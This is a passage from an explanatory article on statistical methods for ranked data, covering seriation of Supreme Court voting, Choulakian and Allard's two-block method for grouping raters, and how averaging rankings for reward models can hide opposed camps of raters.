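$$\frac{\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

where n is the number of objects, σ is the amount of noise and α is how steeply similarity falls with distance. They also proved that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. Going from 100 objects to 10,000 reduces the error about sevenfold. *Wireless Node Ranking via Fourier-Driven Maximum-Likelihood Estimation (extended version)* (2026), which puts radio devices in order, describes a related method called SABRE that first corrects the distances for the bias that noise introduces.

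Choosing which pairs to measure helps, but *Active Seriation* proves that the number of measurements per object must still grow with the logarithm of the number of objects and with the square of the ratio of noise to the smallest gap in similarity. Halving that gap therefore quadruples the measurements needed. With too few measurements, every algorithm fails at least half the time on some data.

These results apply only loosely to raters, because they assume that the errors in different cells of the table are independent, but one careless ranking changes every distance in that rater's row. Having each rater rank more items would help, but adding raters doesn't fix the problem.

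### The Supreme Court

Judges are a favourable test case because the same nine people vote on hundreds of the same questions. Hahsler applied seriation to the US Supreme Court, using data that the mathematician Lawrence Sirovich had compiled from 468 decisions between 1995 and 2002. The distance between two justices is the share of cases in which they voted on opposite sides. This is much like a Kendall distance, with court cases in place of item pairs. Voteview's *The Unidimensional Supreme Court* (2003) reproduces the numbers, shown here as percentages in Hahsler's order:

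| | Ste | Gin | Bre | Sou | O'C | Ken | Reh | Tho | Sca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stevens** | 0 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 33 | 33 | 40 | 44 | 44 |
| **Ginsburg** | 15 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 25 | 27 | 31 | 37 | 37 |
| **Breyer** | 16 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 21 | 25 | 30 | 36 | 35 |
| **Souter** | 17 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 22 | 25 | 29 | 33 | 34 |
| **O'Connor** | 33 | 25 | 21 | 22 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
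| **Kennedy** | 33 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 19 |
| **Rehnquist** | 40 | 31 | 30 | 29 | 16 | 12 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| **Thomas** | 44 | 37 | 36 | 33 | 21 | 18 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| **Scalia** | 44 | 37 | 35 | 34 | 21 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 0 |

The algorithm had no information about the justices' politics, but its order runs from the most liberal to the most conservative. The four liberals disagreed with one another in 14% of cases on average, and the five conservatives in 16%. A liberal and a conservative disagreed in 32% of cases on average.

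The fit is close, but five of the 168 checks on the unrounded figures fail, none by more than 2.4 percentage points. One fails by a single case, because Stevens disagreed with O'Connor 154 times and with Kennedy 153 times.

Voteview tried three other methods, which gave nearly the same line. The biggest difference was that one swapped O'Connor with Kennedy, and Ginsburg with Breyer. In a slightly different set of cases, that method's line correctly accounted for 93.1% of votes in divided decisions. Adding a second dimension raised this to 97.0%, but mainly by improving the fit for Breyer and O'Connor, and Voteview thought the second dimension was probably fitting noise.

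### Where a single line misleads

A neat order is weak evidence that the raters lie on a line, because the algorithm produces one from any data. Hahsler ran several seriation methods on 100 points placed at random on a plane, and they all returned orders. The methods performed similarly on ten real datasets, which Hahsler took as a sign that real data are hard to seriate.

Rankings can have this problem in an extreme form. If all 24 possible rankings of four items were equally common, three independent eigenvectors would share the second-smallest eigenvalue. Any mixture of them would do equally well, so the order would be arbitrary. In a random sample of raters, sampling variation would single out one mixture, and the algorithm would return the resulting order without warning. Checking the Robinson condition doesn't always help. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are all at distance two from each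 other, so every order of three raters who gave them satisfies the condition.

A line can also fail to represent raters who disagree about two unrelated things, though two kinds of split don't always cause this. In *The Dimension of the Supreme Court*, Edelman imagines a court where judges A and B sometimes dissent together and judges D and E sometimes dissent together. Edelman shows that representing the voting patterns requires a plane, but the judges themselves still fit on a line, with C in the middle.

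Ordering raters along a line runs into trouble when their disagreements cut across each other. Suppose four equally large groups of raters agree that A and B are better than C and D, but disagree about which of A and B is best and, independently, about which of C and D is worst. Their rankings are ABCD, BACD, ABDC and BADC. Each group disagrees with two of the others about one pair, and those two disagree with each other about two pairs, so the group belongs between them on the line. No ordering can satisfy this for all four groups, because the groups at the ends of the line aren't between any others.

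The two disagreements have equally good eigenvectors, so the spectral algorithm has no basis for ordering raters by one rather than the other. If one disagreement involved more item pairs, the Fiedler vector would separate raters by the larger disagreement and give the same value to those who differed only on the smaller one, so the results would not show the smaller one.

### Deciding where one block ends

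Seriation orders the raters but doesn't divide them into groups, so an analyst needs a separate rule for where to cut. In the five-rater example, the gap in the Fiedler vector is 0.25 between raters 2 and 5 and 0.51 between raters 5 and 3. Cutting only at the largest gap would put rater 5 in a group with raters 1 and 2, while cutting at both gaps would leave rater 5 alone.

A similar argument concerns the current Supreme Court, where some observers see three blocs of three justices instead of a conservative and a liberal bloc. Feldman, in *It is not a 3-3-3 Supreme Court*, tested this by grouping the justices who agreed most often and then giving each justice a silhouette score. The score takes the average distance to members of the nearest other group, subtracts the average distance to members of the justice's own group, and divides by the larger of the two. It is near 1 for a justice firmly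 inside a group, near 0 for one on the border, and negative for one who would fit better in another group. Two blocs fitted best through the 2024–25 term.

The first four raters in the example have silhouette scores of about 0.8. Rater 5, grouped with raters 1 and 2, scores 0.29. On the earlier court, O'Connor, grouped with the conservatives, scores 0.28. She disagreed with Breyer in 98 cases and with Scalia in 97. Political scientists would call O'Connor a swing justice, while rater 5 is an oddity, but their scores are almost the same, so the silhouette score can identify borderline cases but not why they are borderline.

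Spectral clustering skips the order and groups raters directly by their values in the first few eigenvectors. Natik and Smith point out that a finite amount of data is often enough to recover clusters perfectly, whereas a complete order usually has errors. The division into blocks can therefore be reliable even if the order within each block has errors.

### Ordering items instead of raters

Seriation can also order the items rather than the raters. *Spectral Ranking using Seriation* (Fogel, d'Aspremont and Vojnovic, 2014) treats two items as similar if they win and lose against the same opponents. When every comparison agrees with one ranking, the spectral algorithm recovers that ranking. *A Heuristic for Statistical Seriation* (Dhull, Wang and colleagues) applies seriation to peer review, where reviewers use the rating scale differently but are assumed to share one underlying order of papers.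 Both methods look for a single order and treat departures from it as errors.

That assumption would hide the two camps among the first four raters. These raters split evenly on A versus C, A versus D, B versus C and B versus D. A and D tie for first on the Borda scale at 1.75, and B and C tie at 1.25, but none of the four has A and D as their top two.

Ordering items can still reveal groups of raters if the analysis keeps a separate row for each rater, as Choulakian and Allard's two-block split does. When one block is A and B and the other is C and D, raters 1 and 2 rank A and B above C and D, and raters 3 and 4 do the reverse. Rater 5's ranking, BDAC, alternates between the blocks.

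## Extracting groups of raters by splitting the items into two blocks

Choulakian and Allard look for a block of items and a set of raters who tend to rank those items high, rather than trying to place rater 5 on a line. They then test whether these raters belong together, remove those who pass as a group, and repeat the search on the remaining raters. Each search uses taxicab correspondence analysis, a relative of principal component analysis that adds up absolute values instead of squares.

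### Finding the split

The search starts from a table of Borda scores with one row per rater. With d items, the average score in every row is (d − 1)/2. Subtracting this average makes each row add up to zero, so a positive entry means that the rater puts the item in the top half of the ranking. For the five raters, the average is 1.5 and the table becomes

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
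| **Rater 1 (ABCD)** | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| **Rater 2 (ABDC)** | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| **Rater 3 (DCAB)** | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Rater 4 (DCBA)** | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Rater 5 (BDAC)** | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The aim is to choose some columns and some rows so that the entries where they meet have the largest possible sum. This maximum is the table's cut norm. If r(i,j) is rater i's Borda score for item j, it is

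$$\max_{S,\,T}\;\sum_{i \in T}\sum_{j \in S}\Big(r(i,j)-\frac{d-1}{2}\Big)$$

where S is a block of items and T is a set of raters.

Once we have a block, we keep every rater whose entries on it add up to more than zero. For A and B, the five raters' totals are 2, 2, −2, −2 and 1, so we keep raters 1, 2 and 5, whose totals sum to 5. The block of C and D gives 4, and no other block gives more than 3.5. A and B are therefore the preferred block, and C and D are the less preferred one. Without rater 5, the two blocks would tie at 4.

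The split divides the table into four quadrants. In *Quantification of intrinsic quality of a principal dimension in correspondence analysis*, Choulakian (2021) uses the signs of the entries in each quadrant to judge how easy such a split is to interpret. Here 18 of the 20 entries have the expected sign. Both exceptions belong to rater 5, who puts A in the lower half and D in the upper half. If we sort the rows and columns to match the split, the positive entries gather in two opposite corners, which is why Choulakian and Allard describe the procedure as a seriation.

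With few items, a computer can try every block. Excluding the empty block and the full set, four items have 14 blocks, and nine items, the most that OpenAI's contractors ranked at once, have 510. The number roughly doubles with each extra item and passes a million at 20 items. Choulakian and Allard's software limits exhaustive searches to 20 items by default, and its manual, R Documentation's *Taxicab Correspondance analysis*, describes this as the practical maximum for a desktop computer from 2017. The number of raters matters much less, since each extra rater adds only one total to compute per block.

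For longer lists, a faster algorithm alternates between items and raters. It starts with a block of items and keeps the raters whose entries on those items add up to more than zero. It then keeps the items whose entries over those raters add up to more than zero, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The sum of the entries for the kept items and raters never falls. Choulakian (2014) reports in *Taxicab Correspondence Analysis of Ratings and Rankings* that two or three passes are usually enough.

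The algorithm can stop too early. If we start from rater 5's two favourites, B and D, only raters 4 and 5 have positive totals. Over those two raters, B and D are the only items with positive totals, so the algorithm stops at a sum of 3. Starting from rater 1's favourites gives the correct answer, 5. Choulakian therefore restarts the algorithm from every row of the table and keeps the best result.

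### A score for every rater

The split gives each rater a score. If the less preferred block contains d₁ items, rater i's score is

$$f_i = \frac{2d_1}{d} - \frac{4}{d(d-1)}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{less preferred}} r(i,j)$$

With two blocks of two items, a rater's score is 1 minus a third of their total Borda score for C and D. Raters 1 and 2 each give C and D a total of 1 point, so they score 0.67. Rater 5 gives 2 points and scores 0.33. Raters 3 and 4 each give 5 points and score −0.67. The score is positive exactly when the rater's entries on the preferred block add up to more than zero.

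The formula is easier to understand in terms of pairs. The Borda score of a less preferred item counts the items ranked below it, which can come from its own block or from the preferred block. Over the whole less preferred block, the counts from within the block always add up to d₁(d₁ − 1)/2, however the rater orders it. The rest of the total is the number of reversed pairs, in which the rater puts a less preferred item above a preferred one. Raters 1 and 2 have no reversed pairs, rater 5 has one (D above A), and raters 3 and 4 have all four.

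If the preferred block has d₂ items, there are d₁d₂ pairs with one item from each block. The number of reversed pairs can be anything from 0 to d₁d₂, so there are at most d₁d₂ + 1 different scores. They run from

$$\frac{2d_1d_2}{d(d-1)} \quad\text{down to}\quad -\frac{2d_1d_2}{d(d-1)}$$

and each reversed pair lowers the score by 4/(d(d − 1)).

Choulakian and Allard illustrate this with seven raters and ten items, four of which are less preferred. Four raters rank all the less preferred items below all the preferred ones. Two others give one less preferred item 5 points instead of 3, which puts it above two preferred items. The seventh ranks two less preferred items above two preferred items each. The table shows these raters' scores, then the midpoint and the lowest possible score.

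| Total for the less preferred items | Reversed pairs out of 24 | Rater score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 18 | 12 | 0 |
| 30 | 24 | −0.53 |

Splitting these ten items into blocks of four and six produces at most 25 different scores, however many people rank them. Ordinary correspondence analysis, which uses squares, doesn't sort raters into so few values, which is Choulakian and Allard's main reason for preferring the taxicab version.

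Every ranking of four items contains the same four Borda scores, so every ranking is the same taxicab distance, 0.67, from a row of equal scores. *Distortion in Correspondence Analysis and in Taxicab Correspondence Analysis* (Choulakian, 2024) shows that a rater's score on the first axis can be smaller than this distance but not larger. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a rater is moderate. Rater 5 appeared to be between two camps on the line in the previous section, but the score of 0.33 means that this rater's ranking differs from equal scores partly in a direction other than the first axis.

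### Testing whether a cluster is coherent

Raters with the same positive score form a cluster, but so far we know only that they reverse the same number of pairs. If they reverse different pairs, the reversals may look like variation around a shared preference. If they all reverse the same pair, another split might describe them better.

Choulakian and Allard therefore repeat the whole search on each cluster alone. A cluster is coherent if every member gets the same score as before. In effect, the original split must still be the best one without the other raters. Only clusters with positive scores can be coherent.

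Raters 1 and 2 pass because A and B are still their best block and they still score 0.67. Rater 5 fails because, taken alone, this rater is best described by a preference for B and D, with a score of 0.67 instead of 0.33.

But the result for rater 5 depends on who else is in the cluster. With two blocks of two, a rater with one reversed pair must alternate between the blocks, which leaves four possible rankings: ACBD, ADBC, BCAD and BDAC. Suppose ten raters submit each ranking. The block of A and B then has a sum of 40, and no other block has more than 30, so the cluster is coherent. If we keep only the ten raters who submitted BDAC, they agree completely, but the block of A and B has a sum of 10 and the block of B and D has a sum of 20, so the cluster fails. The test measures whether a cluster's deviations from the split cancel out, not whether its members rank alike.

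### Removing a group and starting again

The coherent clusters found in one round together form a coherent group because the same split is best for each of them. No other block can have a larger sum over the whole group, since it would need a larger sum in at least one cluster.

The next round starts from scratch with all the remaining raters, including those with negative scores, those with a score of zero and those whose clusters failed the test.

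| Round | Raters analysed | Preferred block | Coherent group | Borda scale of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | A, B | 1 and 2 | A 3, B 2, C 0.5, D 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | C, D | 3 and 4 | D 3, C 2, A 0.5, B 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | B, D | 5 | B 3, D 2, A 1, C 0 |

In the second round rater 5 scores −0.33, which makes a test unnecessary. The third round produces a coherent group of one, because any single ranking fits its own best split perfectly.

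The procedure would put every rater in some group, even those with the most unusual rankings, if it were left to run. Choulakian and Allard therefore combine the last, small groups into a noisy group and treat its members as outliers. They don't give a minimum size for a real group, so the analyst has to decide when to stop extracting groups.

The procedure also recovers the two camps from the wine-stain rankings. In the first round, the single-line and short answers are the preferred block. The four raters who like brevity score 0.67, the two who like length score −0.67, and the odd rater scores −0.33. In the second round, the long answer and the essay are the preferred block. The two raters who like length score 0.67 and pass the coherence test. The odd rater's score is now positive, at 0.33, but this rater fails the test and is left for a third round.

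The short answer is second on the first group's Borda scale, as it was in all four members' rankings, but third in the pooled scores. The procedure needed each rater's complete ranking to produce this result.

### The crossing index

A coherent group can still contain raters who mix the two blocks. The crossing index measures how much they do so, by comparing the group's average score with the highest score that its split allows:

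$$\text{crossing index} = 1 - \frac{\text{average rater score}}{2d_1d_2/\big(d(d-1)\big)}$$

If we number the clusters from the highest score down and no possible score is missing, the raters in cluster k have k − 1 reversed pairs. Their crossing index is

$$\frac{2(k-1)}{d_1d_2}$$

which is twice the fraction of pairs they reverse. An index of 0% means that every rater puts the whole preferred block above the whole less preferred one. It would reach 100% if raters reversed half the pairs, when the split would say nothing about their preferences. Members of a coherent group always stay below that level because their scores are positive. In the example with ten items, two reversed pairs give an index of 17% and four give 33%.

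A group's index is the average of its members' indices. If 40 raters submit ABCD and 40 more are spread evenly over the four alternating rankings, the two clusters have indices of 0% and 50%, so the group's index is 25%. A group in which everyone reversed one pair in eight would also have an index of 25%.

The index also doesn't show which items crossed. With six preferred items and four less preferred ones, a rater can reverse four pairs in five ways. For example, a rater with an unexpected favourite might rank one less preferred item above four of the preferred ones, while a rater with an unexpected dislike might rank one preferred item below all four less preferred ones.

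Choulakian and Allard recover some of this detail from a table that counts how many raters in a cluster gave each item each Borda score. In the cluster with four reversed pairs, a less preferred item can have a score of 7 only if it alone is ranked above four preferred items. The number of 7s in the less preferred columns is therefore the number of raters who ranked an item this way. Similar arithmetic gives the other counts.

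### Borda scores after a check

Taxicab correspondence analysis also gives each item a score. It adds up the item's column in the centred table, with signs that depend on which side of the split each rater is on. In a coherent group everyone is on the same side, so this is an ordinary sum. For item j it gives

$$g_j = \frac{2\,\text{Borda scale}(j)}{d-1} - 1$$

The formula only rescales and shifts the Borda scores, so that an item everyone ranks first scores 1 and an item everyone ranks last scores −1. In the first group above, A scores 1, B scores 0.33, and C and D score −0.67.

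The statisticians average rankings the same way a reward model does, but they first check that the raters' rankings run in a similar order, and they split the raters into groups if they don't.

The idea goes back to Choulakian's 2014 paper, which took up the statistician David Cox's argument that similar measurements, such as the answers in an arithmetic test, can be added up as long as they all point in the same direction. To check whether they do, Choulakian's test compares the totals from every way of putting a plus or minus sign in front of each measurement. The plain sum is justified if giving every measurement the same sign produces the most widely spread totals, measured by average absolute deviation. For rankings, the raters take the place of the measurements and the plain sum is the Borda count.

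To apply the test, Choulakian added a row called "nega" to the table of Borda scores. A reversed Borda score counts the items that a rater places above a given item, and the nega row contains each item's total of these reversed scores. For the five raters, the Borda totals for A, B, C and D are 8, 8, 5 and 9, and the nega row is 7, 7, 10 and 6, so every column adds up to 15.

Correspondence analysis normally adjusts for column totals, which would remove the overall popularity of the items that the Borda scale measures. The extra row makes the column totals equal, so the adjustment subtracts the same amount from every Borda score, as in the centred table above.

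After that subtraction, the nega row is the negative of the sum of all the raters' rows. *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (2011) uses a similar trick, adding a row and a column that make every total zero. The cut norm is then a quarter of the largest sum that can be reached by choosing a plus or minus sign for each row and column. The survey also shows how to estimate the cut norm to within a constant factor in polynomial time.

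The nega row also helps interpret the result. It represents the opposite of what the raters said, so a rater on the same side as the nega row conflicts with the group. Choulakian calls this the law of contradiction. In one example from the 2014 paper, five judges assessed ten duck livers, and the third judge fell on the same side as the nega row. That judge had tied the third liver for first place. The liver came third on the Borda count with all five judges and fifth without the third judge. Choulakian called the count without that judge a "modified Borda count" because it used only the judges who were consistent with one another.

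*Globally Homogenous Mixture Components and Local Heterogeneity of Rank Data* (Choulakian, 2016) extended this from removing a few deviant judges to finding several groups. A set of rankings is "globally homogeneous" if no rater has a negative score. If some raters have negative scores, the analyst sets them aside and repeats the analysis on the rest until no negative scores remain, then starts again with the raters set aside.

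This older rule would have put rater 5 in the first group. After raters 3 and 4 leave, the best block for raters 1, 2 and 5 is still A and B, and all three have positive scores. Choulakian and Allard later added a separate test of each cluster, which excludes rater 5.

The 2016 paper also includes a forerunner of the crossing index. This older coefficient compares the group's average score with the best score possible under any split. The two measures can disagree when the blocks have different sizes. One of the paper's examples uses four rankings that all put A first but disagree about B, C and D. The best split is A against the rest, and every rater scores 0.5. The highest possible score is 0.67, for a split into two and two, so the older coefficient is only 75%. The crossing index is 0%, because no rater ranks anything above A.

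### Raters who disagree inside a block

The most serious limitation is that the score ignores the order of items within a block. Choulakian gives an example with two raters and eight items. Both prefer A, B, C and D to the other four, but one ranks them ABCD and the other DCBA. The two raters have the same score and there is no crossing. A, B, C and D tie at 5.5 on the Borda scale, although each rater has a clear favourite.

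With two blocks of four items, 576 rankings receive the highest score. With blocks of four and six, 17,280 rankings do, and two raters with that score can disagree on as many as 21 of the 45 pairs.

The same problem arises with the four groups that couldn't fit on a line, whose rankings are ABCD, BACD, ABDC and BADC. If the groups are equally large, Choulakian and Allard's method puts them all in one coherent cluster with a crossing index of 0%, and A ties with B and C with D on its Borda scale. The line at least separated some of these raters from others.

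In 2016 Choulakian treated such disagreements as "local heterogeneity" and looked for them on later axes. One finds the second axis by subtracting from the table the pattern that the first axis explains, then repeating the search on what remains. In the example with eight items, the second axis separates A from D. Choulakian and Allard's method uses only the first axis, so an analyst interested in these disagreements has to look for them separately.

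They left it out on purpose. Discussing an election among psychologists, they point to an earlier model that had separate groups for the rankings BCADE and BCAED, and call the difference unimportant. That is reasonable for finding the main division in an electorate, especially when the difference concerns last place. It is harder to defend for a reward model, because training pushes the chatbot towards the highest-scoring responses. If half of a group puts A first and the other half puts B first, that disagreement may matter more than their shared dislike of C and D.

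One remedy is to take a coherent group and run the method again on its preferred block alone. With only A and B in the table, the raters who prefer A would separate from those who prefer B. *Uncovering the riffled independence structure of ranked data* (Huang and Guestrin, 2012) describes a related approach. It assumes that the order within one block is independent of the order within the other, and that a riffle shuffle then interleaves the two. It can keep dividing the blocks into smaller ones. But it divides the items, whereas Choulakian and Allard divide the raters, so it doesn't list which raters belong to which group.

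### Too few raters, and the order of removal

Choulakian and Allard assume there are many more raters than items. They don't give a minimum ratio, but both of their datasets have at least 500 raters per item. The coherence test needs many raters because a cluster passes only if its members' differences roughly cancel, and a few raters may share a quirk by chance, which would keep their differences from canceling.

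A cluster of one rater passes only if the two blocks are as equal in size as possible and the rater has no reversed pairs, because otherwise the rater's own ranking always has a better split. Splitting nine items into four and five allows ten different positive scores, so even 40 raters who all leaned the same way would average only four per cluster. Many of these clusters could fail because they were small, and their members could end up in the noisy group without holding unusual views.

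The method also needs complete rankings. The software doesn't accept missing values, although Choulakian and Allard expect that the approach can handle ties and partial rankings. Choulakian handled them in 2016 by giving tied items the average of the scores they would otherwise have received. That works when people rank their top few items and leave the rest tied, but it doesn't help when different people have seen different items.

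Even with plenty of raters, the groups depend on the order in which the method removes them. Suppose 40 raters submit ABCD and ten submit BDAC. The first split places A and B above C and D. The ten BDAC raters have a positive score but fail the coherence test, so they form their own group in the second round. If 30 more raters are added, ten for each of the other alternating rankings (ACBD, ADBC and BCAD), the cluster becomes coherent, and the same ten BDAC raters are included in a first group of 80.

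The ten BDAC raters also can't leave the first group later. If another 20 raters submit DBCA, they form the second group, with B and D as its preferred block. The BDAC raters would score 0.67 on that split, twice their score on the first. But the method has already removed them, and it never checks whether a removed rater would fit better in a later group.

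## Two rater populations that earn the same reward

Two populations, each with 400 raters, rank the same four items. In Population 1, 280 raters submit ABCD and 120 submit the reverse, DCBA. In Population 2, 160 raters submit ABCD and the other 240 divide evenly among all 24 possible orders. Population 1 has two opposed camps, while Population 2 has one camp and 240 raters with no shared preference. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons would give each item the same score in both populations.

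In Population 1, 280 raters prefer A to B. In Population 2, the 160 ABCD raters prefer A to B, and so do half of the other 240, which again makes 280. The same count works for every pair, so an item that comes earlier in the alphabet always has a share of 70% over a later one. The Borda scale follows by adding shares:

| Item | Shares over the other three | Borda scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 | 2.1 |
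| B | 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.7 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 | 1.3 |
| D | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 | 0.9 |

The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these shares are 0.65, 0.21, −0.21 and −0.65. They imply that 61% of raters prefer A to B and 79% prefer A to D, but the true figure is 70% for both. These errors are the same in the two populations, so a developer can't detect the hidden camp from how badly the model fits. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both random misjudgements and differences between people as hidden context, and here one can replace the other without changing the scores.

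### How much averaging discards

A full description of a population gives the fraction of raters who submit each order. With d items there are d! orders, and the fractions add up to one, so d! − 1 of them are free to vary. There are only d(d − 1)/2 pairwise shares, and the Borda scale has only d − 1 free numbers because its d entries always have the same total.

| Items | Free numbers in the rankings | Pairwise shares | Free numbers in the Borda scale |
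|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 119 | 10 | 4 |
| 9 | 362,879 | 36 | 8 |

Crisman and Orrison (2015), in *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory*, describe which information about the votes the Borda count and pairwise shares keep. They treat the list of vote counts as a point in a space with d! dimensions and divide that space into independent parts. Apart from the total number of voters, the Borda count depends on a single part with d − 1 dimensions. Pairwise shares also depend on a second part, with (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 dimensions, which records loops such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The vote counts can vary along the remaining dimensions, of which there are 17 for four items, without changing any pairwise share.

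Infinitely many populations therefore share any typical Borda scale. In the example, mixing Populations 1 and 2 in any proportion produces another population with shares of 70%. More comparisons would measure the shares more precisely but wouldn't narrow down which of these populations they came from.

Some other summaries keep more information. A table of how many raters put each item in each position has (d − 1)² free numbers, and it separates the two populations because everyone in Population 1 puts A first or last, while 120 raters in Population 2 put it second or third. But the table can't distinguish a population split equally between ABCD and BADC from one split equally between ABDC and BACD.

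### What the two-block method finds

In Population 1, the best split puts A and B above C and D. The 280 ABCD raters' entries for A and B add up to 560, and no other block totals more than 420. The ABCD raters all score 0.67 and pass the coherence test, while the DCBA raters score −0.67. In the second round, the method analyses only the 120 DCBA raters, who form a coherent group with C and D as its preferred block. Both groups have a crossing index of 0%. The method therefore recovers both camps and their exact sizes, which the average ranking did not show.

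The best split is the same in Population 2, where A and B have a sum of 440 and no other block has more than 360. This time the raters have five different scores:

| Reversed pairs | Rater score | Different orders | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 4 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| 3 | −0.33 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | −0.67 | 4 | 40 |

Both clusters with positive scores pass the test, so the first group has 240 raters. The cluster of 200 has no crossing and the cluster of 40 has an index of 50%, so the group's index is 8.3%.

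The next round covers the other 160 raters, none of whom belongs to the ABCD camp. Their best block is C and D. Forty raters put both C and D above A and B, and another 40 reverse one pair. Both clusters are coherent, so the method outputs a second group of 80 raters with a crossing index of 25%.

All 80 come from the part of the population that was spread evenly over every order, which as a whole has no preference for C and D. The 160 raters lean towards C and D only because the first round removed everyone who leaned towards A and B. The coherence test can't detect this, because it checks whether the split fits the raters in the cluster, not how they came to be there.

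In the third round, four blocks tie for the last 80 raters, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. An analyst who stopped here would call these 80 the noisy group, and the first and second groups would each contain another 80 of the 240 evenly spread raters. If all 240 had been answering at random, the noisy group would contain only a third of them.

Population 2 isn't a special case. When raters answer at random and all 24 orders are equally common, the 14 possible blocks tie exactly. In a real sample of such raters, small chance differences decide which block wins. The first coherent group then contains about a third of the raters if the winning block has two items, and about a quarter if it has one or three.

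### Which outputs separate the two cases

| | Population 1, first group | Population 1, second group | Population 2, first group | Population 2, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raters** | 280 | 120 | 240 | 80 |
| **Preferred block** | A, B | C, D | A, B | C, D |
| **Crossing index** | 0% | 0% | 8.3% | 25% |
| **Different orders** | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| **Borda scale (A, B, C, D)** | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.75, 2.08, 0.92, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.75, 2.25, 2.25 |

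Size is the weakest clue because a group of 80 raters out of 400 looks important, yet it would be even larger if more raters had answered at random.

The crossing index is more useful. Evenly spread rankings of four items always produce an index of 25% when the split is two against two, because half of the group has no reversed pairs and the other half has one. Random answers would be unlikely to produce an index near 0%. But an index of 25% is ambiguous, because a real camp with some unsteady members could also produce it, as the earlier mixed group of ABCD and alternating rankings did.

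The orders inside the group settle that case. Half of the raters in the mixed group submit the same order, whereas Population 2's second group has eight orders with ten raters each. With nine or ten items, few rankings repeat, so counting orders no longer works and an analyst needs a measure of spread. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) discusses an agreement index, which is the gap between the shares of raters preferring each item in a pair, averaged over all pairs. The index depends only on these pairwise shares, so it is 0.4 for both full populations. Within the second groups, it is 1 for Population 1 and 0.5 for Population 2.

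The pairs show where the 0.5 comes from. In Population 2's second group, seven in eight raters prefer C to A, and the other three pairs that cross the blocks split the same way. But the group divides evenly on A against B and on C against D. The rater score ignores the order inside a block, so selecting random raters by score produces agreement on which block ranks higher, but not on the order within each block. Selection can't explain why all 120 raters in the other population's second group prefer D to C. An even division wouldn't prove that a group is false, because a real camp might be indifferent between C and D. The comparison is clearest when both rounds use the same two blocks, as they do here.

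Faliszewski and colleagues designed another index to distinguish opposed camps from general disorder, and it doesn't need the two-block method. It takes the smallest total Kendall distance from the raters to any single ranking, then measures how much that total falls when two rankings are allowed and each rater is compared with the nearer one. In both populations the best single ranking is ABCD, at a total distance of 720. Adding DCBA reduces the total to 0 in Population 1 but only to 440 in Population 2. After scaling so that two equal and opposite camps score 1, the polarisation index is 0.60 for Population 1 and 0.23 for Population 2.

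Even perfectly spread rankings don't score zero on this index, because every order has its reverse somewhere in the population. Faliszewski and colleagues report a score of 0.232 for eight candidates and 0.024 for 500. Finding the best rankings exactly is impractical for large problems, so they use approximations.

### Comparing the groups with simulated noise

Choulakian and Allard present their method as exploratory and don't provide a significance test for its groups. They give standard errors for a group's Borda scale, but these are valid only if the group is real. In Population 2's second group, the standard error for each item is 0.09, so the lead of C and D over A and B looks very secure.

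The problem isn't peculiar to rankings. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) warns that many clustering algorithms return clusters whether or not the data contain any. Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, describe a general remedy. The analyst picks a model of the data that has no clusters, fits it to the real data, simulates many datasets from it and runs the same clustering method on each. If k of the m simulated datasets have a result at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is

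$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

With 99 simulations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

A simple model of rankings without opposed camps assumes that some fraction of raters submit the Borda order and the rest pick an order at random. Shares of 70% imply that the fraction is 40%, and the model then describes Population 2 exactly. We can use the number of raters who place both C and D above A and B as the test statistic. In datasets simulated from this model, that number would usually be within about 6 of 40. Population 1 has 120 such raters, far outside that range, so the test would support the existence of a second camp there. Population 2 has 40, which is typical of the simulated datasets.

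The answer would be different under another reasonable model, in which all 400 raters share the order ABCD but make errors. In a Mallows model with Spearman distance, a ranking's probability falls exponentially with the sum of the squared differences between each item's rank and its place in the shared order. If we set the noise so that the Borda scale almost matches the earlier one (2.10, 1.71, 1.29 and 0.90), the pairwise shares range from 60% to 79%. A reward model would still give the items nearly the same scores as before, because those scores depend only on each item's total.

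Running the two-block method on the expected counts from this model produces a first group of about 240 raters, as in Population 2, but with a crossing index of 19%. The second group has about 94 raters and prefers A and C. Under this model, only about 18 raters place both C and D on top, so Population 2's 40 would look highly significant.

The second test would correctly reject the idea that everyone in Population 2 shares one order and makes small errors, because 240 of its members have no common order. But this wouldn't show that the raters who favour C and D are a camp. *Clustering strategy and method selection* makes the general point that rejecting a model without clusters doesn't validate each cluster an algorithm found. Hennig and Lin add that every application needs its own cluster-free model, and that p-values are too small if another such model also fits the data and tends to produce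 stronger apparent clusters. An analyst of rater data should therefore try several kinds of noise, including purely random raters.

### Significance tests for ranked data

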